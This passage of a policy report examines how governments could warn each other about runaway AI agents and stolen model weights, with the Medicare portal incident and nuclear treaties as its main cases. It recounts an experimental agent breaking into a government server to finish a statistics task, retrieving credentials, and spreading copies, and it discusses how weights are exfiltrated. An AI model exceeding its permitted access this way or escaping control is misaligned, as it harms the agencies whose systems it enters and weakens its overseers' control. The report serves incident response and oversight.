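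After a loss of control, the notified country has to help stop the agent. Chinese network operators could begin by blocking traffic to and from the addresses the agent uses. This takes minutes, but the agent can rent new addresses, and blocking a large hosting company would also cut off its innocent customers. The hosting companies could isolate the servers on the American list, and hospitals or utilities that the agent had not reached could take vulnerable systems offline as a precaution. Companies and banks could cancel the passwords, keys and payment accounts the agent was using, and without a way to pay, it could not rent more servers.

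Searching for unknown copies is harder. Hosting companies need something to look for, such as a file name or a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a file). If each copy of the agent includes the model, it needs expensive chips that only some data centres have, so there are fewer places to search. If the copies call a model that runs elsewhere, each may be a small program that could run on almost any machine, but whoever runs the model can cut off all the copies at once.

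Finally, a government that has been warned can refrain from retaliating, which takes little effort and may be the most important response. Officials who find an American AI agent reading a ministry's files will suspect espionage, but an earlier warning gives them a reason to wait before acting.

Speed matters because the agent can copy itself faster than people can disconnect the copies. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours. Then *N* copies become *N* × 2^(*t*/6) after *t* hours, so the eight copies that the developer could not stop would become 128 after a day. Disconnecting half of them would delay the agent by only six hours. If China disconnected its five copies at once but the three in other countries kept running, there would be eight again in about eight and a half hours. A real agent would eventually run short of money or servers, but while the copies keep doubling,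 disconnecting only some of them gains little time, so every country with a copy needs the warning.

### The Medicare incident

In 2026 such a warning was slow to reach Australia, even though it came from a company in a friendly country. Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In June an OpenAI agent got into a website where the agency publishes Medicare statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

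The best record is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time (UTC+10).

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. According to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from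 another federal agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without logging in, and read internal files.

This happened at around 4 to 5am on Friday 19 June in Canberra. It was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, which is why Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave the date as 18 June.

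Nobody noticed the Medicare intrusion when it happened. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to review older training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia for another four weeks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

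At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about security flaws. The five-paragraph email described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports. Services Australia staff found the email at 2.12pm the next day, a Friday, during their daily check of the inbox. They began to validate the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The same day, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

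The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email, on about 19 September. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered a briefing. By then the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. Government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

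Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. He said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it had done so was unacceptable (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the incident in a speech at the United Nations.

### Where the time went

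| Step | Time in Canberra | Delay since the step before | Could a government channel have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5am | | |
| OpenAI records the intrusion | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | No, because OpenAI did not know |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | At least 29 days | Only if OpenAI had told the US government sooner |
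| Staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35½ hours | Yes, with a duty officer awake to receive it |
| Staff confirm the flaw | 15 September | 4 days | Partly |
| The prime minister's office hears | About 19 September | About 4 days | Yes, because the message would have gone to a national office first |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | About 5 days | No, since the channel is for governments |

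The email was sent just under 83 days after the intrusion. Press reports give the gap as 84 days because they count from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

Word of the intrusion reached the prime minister's office about 92 days after it happened. A government channel could have saved at most nine of those days, and probably fewer, because someone still had to check that the flaw existed. If OpenAI had also had to tell the American government on the day it recorded the intrusion, and the American government had told the Australian government the same day, that would have saved another 29 days. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the remaining 54.

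The delay did fairly little harm. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept access to the server, so nothing was spreading while the email went unread. But anyone else could still have exploited the flaw during that time. If an agent had still been copying itself, the unread email alone could have been disastrous. At the doubling rate used above, eight copies would have become about 480 in those 35 and a half hours.

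After reading the email, the agency investigated for eleven days before it first called OpenAI, even though the people best able to explain the intrusion had offered to do so. This was the only delay that both sides could easily have avoided. A message sent through a government channel should therefore name an engineer whom the recipient can call at once.

### What OpenAI and the government disagree about

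OpenAI's accounts differ. In its September email, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, it stated publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. In the email, it also mentioned only "a small test file" that the model created on the server, but in the later statement it referred to files in the plural. The company may have learned more in between, but a recipient who relied on the email might have left exposed passwords in use.

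Albanese told reporters that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and had written data to a government database. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, offered a milder explanation after studying archived versions of the portal. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened the portal to guests, so the agent may have followed a route that the site provided. The files the agent wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had generated on every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was still unclear whether this was a hack.

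The later evidence favours the more serious reading. After The Record published its report, OpenAI stated that the model had run commands, retrieved credentials and read source code, none of which guests should be able to do. Services Australia's testers had also confirmed a flaw. As of early October, however, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which would settle the matter.

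OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the agent probably did not reach anyone's medical records. The portal holds statistics and is separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims and payments, according to the government's account in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Their conclusion depends largely on OpenAI's review of its own logs.

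The portal was one of several Australian sites. OpenAI also named the Victorian health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, the count had reached at least five. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September, the day Albanese spoke. It said the institute's case fell below its disclosure thresholds, which it did not publish, because the data its agents obtained seemed to be public.

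### Apologies and reviews

OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for how it had handled them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. It has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and expanded its monitoring. Kwon told the committee that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

Albanese set up a taskforce to examine how the government responds to AI-related cyber incidents, including possible legislation and police action. His department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), also reviewed whether the government is ready for risks from AI more broadly. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats the Medicare case as an early real-world example of the governance problems that advanced AI brings. It examines companies'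 reporting obligations and how agencies escalate incidents and share information with one another. It needed to cover both because OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the case, and Australian officials accounted for the other nine.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. But Australian law would have been hard to apply to OpenAI's engineers in August. A duty to report incidents to the American government, together with a channel for it to notify the Australian government, would cover that gap.

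### Two nuclear precedents

Governments have already had to work out how to admit dangerous accidents to one another. Under the US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971, one of Ruhl's two models, each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when either could create a risk of war. They use the 1963 hotline for urgent messages.

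The agreement does not require either side to report every accident. It does not cover a bomb that falls from a country's aircraft over its own territory and poses no risk of detonation. In less serious cases, each government commits to acting in ways the other will not misread, and may send or request information.

The second precedent covers civilian accidents. Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and the Swedes soon worked out that the contamination had come from the east. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

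Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments had negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. It must also report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction. Each country names a point of contact that is available at all hours.

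The convention lists the information the notifying state must send, to the extent it is available. Most of the items have a counterpart for a runaway AI agent.

| What the 1986 convention requires | Counterpart for a runaway agent |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the agent escaped, from which servers, and what it is doing |
| The facility or activity involved | The developer and the kind of system |
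| The assumed or established cause, and the likely course of events | The suspected fault, and whether the agent is still copying itself |
| Quantity, composition and height of the release | Number of copies, what they can do, and whether they carry their own model |
| Weather and water conditions | None; the nearest thing is a list of the accounts and credentials the agent holds |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Logs from servers and networks |
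| Protective measures taken or planned outside the site | Copies stopped, keys cancelled, flaws fixed |
| How the release will probably behave over time | The rate of copying so far, with no reliable forecast |

The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states report them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, declared that they would. Governments got a broad civilian treaty quickly by leaving the most secret systems to voluntary promises and bilateral agreements such as the one of 1971. The September 2026 understandings between Washington and Beijing similarly separate an AI incident channel from a military memorandum.

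### What carries over to software

The convention's trigger suits AI well. A state must report when a release is likely, even if nobody has fallen ill, and it may give an assumed cause and correct it later. OpenAI spent four weeks trying to establish the facts before it wrote to Australia. A rule like the one from 1986 would have required a short first message in August. The convention's rule on private companies also suits AI, since private laboratories build most advanced models.

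The greatest difference between nuclear and AI incidents is that other countries can detect radiation themselves. The Soviet Union could hide Chernobyl for less than three days because Swedish instruments detected the fallout. By contrast, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. A government loses little by disclosing an incident early if it expects others to find out, but it has a reason to stay quiet if it expects to escape notice. Detection does not always lead to an admission, however. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source.

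The spread of a runaway AI agent is also harder to predict than that of nuclear fallout. Meteorologists can forecast where the wind will carry fallout from a reactor, but an agent can reach four countries within an hour, and nobody can forecast where it will go next. But engineers who find every copy of the agent can delete them all in an afternoon, while the land around Chernobyl is still contaminated forty years later.

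The two treaties also expect the notifying state to deal with the hazard at its source. In 1971 the negotiators could assume that a weapon's owner would disarm it. An AI developer cannot do the same after a loss of control, and the servers may be in the recipient's territory. The recipient therefore has to do most of the work, but neither treaty obliges it to act. The closest nuclear model is a companion 1986 convention on assistance, under which a country can ask others for help after an accident and they decide whether they can give it. An AI agreement could adapt that arrangement by having each side state in advance what help it could provide, such as disconnecting a listed server within an hour.

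### Proposals for emergency response

China has gone further than the United States in fitting AI into its general emergency planning. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of security incident and four levels of severity. The committee's broader framework for AI safety lists "prevent loss of control" among its principles. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe these documents in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* but note that Chinese rules still mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

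Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies. In these policies, developers commit in advance to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to add specific safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. One example is the voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including lines for loss of control. A developer whose model crosses a red line may have to stop developing it or withhold it from the public.

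These policies mainly cover prevention and monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that keep fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes. They would make a runaway agent less likely, but they include no instructions for a duty officer in Beijing who has to respond to one. They could still support a notification channel, because if the leading developers in both countries used similar red lines, the two governments could agree to call each other about any system that crosses one and gets out of its developer's network.

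The Center for American Progress also recommended an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time, and a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations. It suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. Briefing a rival on a past failure is an easy way to practise warning it about a current one, because each side learns what the other will ask.

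The US government had reportedly floated a lighter idea, under which American and Chinese laboratories would police themselves and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considered self-policing inadequate. Direct contact between companies could still be the fastest way to stop an agent, since a developer in San Francisco could call a hosting company in Shanghai without going through diplomats. But direct contact can also be slow. OpenAI sent its Medicare email directly to the affected organisation, where staff checked the inbox once a day. Companies should contact each other directly, but their governments should send the same warning at the same time.

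Developers also have to stop adding to the problem at home. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. A government that receives a warning will want to know whether the developer has taken similar steps. If the system is still running with the same fault, other countries may have to start disconnecting its copies again the next day.

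### Embarrassment, secrets and thresholds

Governments may be too embarrassed to use the channel, and the Medicare incident gives this concern some support. OpenAI disclosed the incident and received a rebuke from the prime minister, a summons to a parliamentary hearing and calls for legal action. It might have avoided all of this by staying silent. But much of the anger was about the delay and the public inbox, and a prompt call to the right office would have avoided both. The EU's Code of Practice tries to make reporting less damaging by stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Two governments could adopt the same rule for their messages. The rule would not prevent bad press, so some incidents will reach the channel only if domestic law requires companies to report them and punishes those that don't.

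A warning can also reveal a capability. When OpenAI explained what happened in Australia, it disclosed that it had an unreleased model that could get into a government server, even when its task was only to look up some statistics. That information would interest Chinese analysts. This is a limited objection to sending warnings, because the sender need only describe what the agent did on foreign machines, and an agent that has crossed a border has usually left traces there that local engineers can study.

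The lack of an agreed threshold is the most serious of these problems. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress accepted this as a starting point and suggested a narrow definition that the two sides could widen later. But it also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different Chinese definitions of "loss of control". A government that wanted to avoid agreement could argue about the definition indefinitely.

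The nuclear convention shows that a channel can work with a vague threshold. It doesn't specify how large a release must be to matter for another country's safety, and leaves each government to judge. Governments can judge this more easily for radiation than for AI incidents, because scientists everywhere measure radiation in the same units. AI incidents are also far more common than reactor accidents. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, and it is spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for others. If every such incident produced an urgent message, duty officers would soon stop reading the messages carefully.

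Thresholds based on damage have the opposite fault. The Medicare intrusion endangered nobody's life or property, so it would not meet the threshold Elmgren and Koh suggested. It falls even further short of the emergencies Zhang and colleagues describe, which involve dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, it might produce an alert as a near miss, but only if an assessor thought it could have caused severe harm. Yet it led Australia's prime minister to complain at the United Nations, even though Australia is an American ally. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and officials in Beijing had found the agent first, they would have seen commands from an American company's systems and missing credentials, and could reasonably have suspected espionage.

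The two governments could therefore add a trigger for any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other government's systems, whether or not it causes damage. This trigger is easy to apply because the developer can tell from its logs whose server the agent entered. It would also produce few messages, since most of the organisations that OpenAI's agents affect are presumably private. And it covers the accidents that a foreign government is most likely to mistake for an attack, even when they do almost no harm.

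## Theft of model weights

When thieves copy a model's weights, the developer's own copy keeps working, so the developer may take months to notice. When a government then warns other countries, the stolen model may not have hurt anyone yet. No government wants another country's runaway agent on its hospital servers, but many would like a copy of another country's best model, so the warning may also tempt them to seek the stolen weights.

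### What the thief gets

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, vast amounts of data and much trial and error, and the weights hold the results. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, a thief who has the weights needs only chips and a description of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

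The developer also cannot block a thief's dangerous requests or close the thief's account. The thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, points out that retraining may be unnecessary, because developers keep versions for testing and research that have no safeguards.

Nobody can reverse a theft once copies have spread, because anyone with a copy can make more. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with researchers, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Governments can still make a stolen model harder to use. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial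 data centres, where takedown requests have some chance of working. Such requests would do little against a thief who owns enough chips to run the model.

A developer has the best chance of noticing a theft while the thief is copying the files. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief can copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. If the developer limits the connection to ten megabits per second, the thief needs more than 18 days and is much more likely to set off an alarm. Once the thief has copied the last file, the developer sees nothing further. The harm appears later, at a bank or a ministry, and investigators there can connect it to the theft only if somebody has warned them that a model was stolen.

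### Four kinds of thief

Whether a theft is a shared risk depends on the thief.

| Thief | Likely aim | Would the notified government want the theft stopped? | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Selling copies, or using the model for fraud and extortion | Usually, unless it shelters the group | Incident channel |
| Insider acting alone | Money, revenge, or a belief that the model should be public | Probably | Incident channel |
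| Rival company | Catching up without paying for the training | Doubtful if the company is one of its own | Police and courts; the incident channel if copies spread |
| Rival state | Espionage, military use, or help for its own industry | Not if it is the thief | Other channels |

Elmgren and Koh include "third-party theft" among the shared risks but do not define a third party. A rival company is hard to classify. Suppose a Chinese laboratory steals an American model without any instruction from Beijing. No government intended the theft, and under the legal tests for state responsibility it is a private crime. But Chinese officials might be pleased with the result, and asking for their help would in effect mean asking them to investigate a company whose success they want. Theft by a private party is therefore a shared risk only if the government receiving the notice would also be harmed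 by it.

Model weights stolen by a state may be less likely to spread uncontrollably than weights stolen by criminals. An intelligence service gains most from a copy that nobody else has, while a criminal may sell the same file to anyone who pays. However, states can also lose control of what they hold. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, used an attack tool that had leaked from the NSA.

### Which attackers can do what

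To work out how well a company must protect its weights, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and storming the building. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
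|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can each carry out more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers of defence |
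| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach security level 5 (SL5). Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

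Companies' defences have improved since then, but there is also more reason to attack them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. This is an outside estimate, and the companies do not publish enough for anyone to check it. If the estimate is right, these developers can probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service.

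The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, is trying to make the highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. In the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in isolated enclaves and physically limit how fast data can leave, so that a thief who defeated every other defence could still copy them only slowly. They are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Such an incident would be a loss of control, but engineers might at first see only a large, unapproved transfer.

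These levels are a weak basis for attributing a theft, because a thief who gets past defences meant to stop criminals isn't necessarily a state. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but no defence stops all of them. A state can also use simple methods, and has good reason to if it wants to look like a gang. RAND's ratings describe a single operation, but criminals can try many times. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The ratings also date from 2024, before AI agents could find software flaws as well as they can now. A clever break-in is therefore some evidence of a state, but weaker evidence than it was two years ago.

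### What China would want with American weights

Motive alone doesn't show whether a state was behind a theft. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China's incentives were mixed (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He argued that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing. The best models now help with hacking. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. The developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which an intelligence service might want even more than the weights.

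Lohn also gave reasons why China might hold back from stealing models. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable model, whereas China wants its models to reach as many users as possible, a goal that cheap, freely available models suit well. Beijing blocks American AI services at home and promotes Chinese chips even when this causes shortages. It may also fear sabotage, since research cited by Lohn shows that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. A government that stole a model could not be sure it was free of such triggers. This is a stronger reason not to deploy a stolen model than not to study it.

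American officials who discover a theft should therefore treat China as one suspect among several. They would probably be wrong to assume that China is guilty, but it would be careless to notify China without considering that it might be.

### What has become public

No theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer's own network had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

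The closest public cases did not involve weights. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group could use the model but did not have a copy, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI had found no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in such a room would be more useful for stealing ideas than weights.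 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short conversation can reveal some of the know-how behind a model, while weights fill many gigabytes or terabytes.

The case also shows how hard it is to tell a lone insider from a state's agent. Prosecutors alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer replied that the official was a relative by marriage. On 6 November Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the only charge in the OpenAI case, intercepting oral communications. Later that month, the defence asserted in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that this presumed their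 investigation was over, and a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). More than six weeks after the arrest, he had not been charged with acting for a government, even though investigators had the device, camera footage, the employer's cooperation and a suspect in custody.

### Why distillation is not weight theft

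The most public dispute between Washington and Beijing over AI theft concerns distillation. A company that distils a rival's model sends it many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The company never receives the rival's weights. It still needs its own chips and engineers, and its model may not match the original. The rival can see the questions arriving and close the accounts that send them, although it may struggle to distinguish distillation from heavy use by an ordinary customer. RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods of attack only because its study covers imitation as well as copying.

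In April 2026 a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, doubted whether the resulting models would keep their abilities over time. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, often via resellers known as "transfer stations" that hid where the requests came from.

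The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale of the copying, the disguises and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. They judged that the six companies they accused of copying had probably acted with the Chinese government's "awareness". Awareness is much less than instruction or control, so the agencies did not accuse the Chinese state of the copying in their advisory.

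China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The two governments have opposite interests. American companies paid for the original models, and Washington regards their lead as a matter of national security. Distillation saves Chinese companies time and money, and cheap models help China reach more users. Lohn told the commission that nobody can be certain whether distillation breaks American laws against hacking, copyright infringement or economic espionage, so Washington can call it theft while Beijing treats it, at worst, as a breach of contract.

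Distillation does not belong on an incident channel. It goes on for months, it requires no emergency response, and reporting it means naming a culprit. If American officials reported it as "theft", their Chinese counterparts might start to see every message on the channel as a trade complaint. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing that theft of weights means copying the actual files without permission, which would not require either to change its view of distillation.

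### The duty to report stolen nuclear material

Governments already have rules for warning each other about stolen uranium and plutonium. Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, requires a state to take appropriate steps, as soon as possible after a theft or a credible threat of one, to inform other states that appear to be concerned. States must also name points of contact, help recover the material if asked, and make sure it is returned. Article 6 lets them withhold information that would endanger their security. The convention covers civilian material, and both the United States and China belong to it.

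Two details would suit an AI agreement. A credible threat of theft is enough to trigger a warning, so a state need not wait until the theft is complete. The victim state also decides which other states appear to be concerned, so it doesn't have to notify all of them.

Alongside the convention, the IAEA runs a looser, voluntary scheme called the *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. It was set up in 1995 to help states exchange information about nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents reported by states by the end of 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 359 of all the incidents probably had a link to trafficking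 or malicious use.

The database shows that states will voluntarily share embarrassing information for decades, but it is harder to tell how much they leave out. In 2024, only 32 of the 145 participating states submitted reports, according to Global Issues' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025). The other 113 may have had nothing to report, or may have withheld incidents. Most of the material is also far less sensitive than a frontier model. A rival cannot learn how advanced a country's research is from a report that a hospital is missing a radioactive source.

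The analogy with weights fails most clearly on recovery, but stolen nuclear material often stays missing too. Almost 55% of the nuclear cases, or about 400, were thefts during transport, and Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reports that the material remained missing in more than 59% of those, or roughly 240. Warnings about missing material are still useful because border guards can look for it and doctors can recognise radiation burns. A warning about stolen weights would similarly give hospitals and banks time to prepare.

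Article 5's duty to return stolen material has no equivalent for software. Chinese police who send back stolen American uranium no longer have it, but if they find stolen American weights on a server in Shanghai, they can hand over the disk and keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that they had. A government sending a notice must therefore consider how the recipient might use it.

### What a notice could safely contain

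A useful first notice could be very short. It might report that someone copied a model on or about 3 March, that the model can find and exploit flaws in common server software, and that hospitals and utilities should install certain updates within two days. It would add that the thief's identity is unknown and that another message will follow within 24 hours. The recipient could protect itself without learning where the weights were, how the model worked or which company had lost it.

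How much more to include depends on how far the copies have spread.

| Situation | What to send | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| One thief seems to have the only copy | The likely kind of misuse, the date of the theft and protective steps | Server addresses, suspects' names, and digital fingerprints of the files |
| Someone is offering copies for sale | The same, plus a warning that more people may soon have the model | The seller's name and contact details |
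| Anyone can download the model | Addresses of known copies and fingerprints that help hosting companies find others | Advice on removing the model's remaining safeguards |

Fingerprints are a modest help even in the last case, because changing a single number in the file produces a different one.

The table doesn't resolve the case of a thief who keeps the only stolen copy on a server in the recipient's country. Only the local police can seize it, and telling them where to look may give their government the model. American officials could first ask the hosting company to switch the server off, but the company would probably have to tell its own authorities. Whether to tell the police can't be set in a template because it depends on what the thief is likely to do. Letting Beijing get a copy may do less harm than letting the thief sell the model to a terrorist group, but waiting may be wiser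 if the thief is a bored student who has not shared it.

### Would anyone tell its chief rival?

Sceptics may reply that no government would send even the short version. The notice would reveal that an American laboratory had failed to protect its most valuable asset. Chinese intelligence officers would also race to find the copy, and they may have better contacts among the criminals selling it. If China were the thief, the message would reveal that the Americans had noticed, when they would probably prefer to keep watching. The US government might not even know about the theft, because California's law does not require a company to report stolen weights until someone gets hurt.

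This objection is strong while a single thief holds the only stolen copy, because the harm is still hypothetical, secrecy may help the police, and the government receiving the notice would gain more than the one sending it. The nuclear convention is only limited reassurance, because officials could plausibly invoke an exception like the one in Article 6 every time a frontier model is stolen.

The case for secrecy weakens once copies of the stolen model are public. Chinese intelligence can then download it like anyone else, so keeping quiet only delays the people trying to defend their networks. Criminals might also use the model against Chinese targets. If investigators in Beijing recognised an American model in an attack on their banks, they might conclude that the US government was behind it. A US government that knows of the theft therefore has a selfish reason to disclose it early, since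 a message before the attack would be more believable than a denial afterwards.

The two governments could therefore promise less than Article 5 requires. Each would tell the other when it learns that a stolen model with dangerous abilities is publicly available, or that someone is preparing to use one against the other country. This promise would cover Elmgren and Koh's own example, in which stolen weights are already spreading across global networks. It would not cover a theft discovered on the first night, so neighbouring countries could still lose the days when a warning would help them most.

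## Misuse by criminals and other non-state groups

A criminal rarely needs to steal a model's weights, because capable models are cheap to rent and many are free to download. American and Chinese officials readily describe criminal misuse as a common problem. But a message between governments helps less with this than with a runaway agent, because the police have to find the culprits and collect evidence that a court will accept.

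### What AI adds to crime

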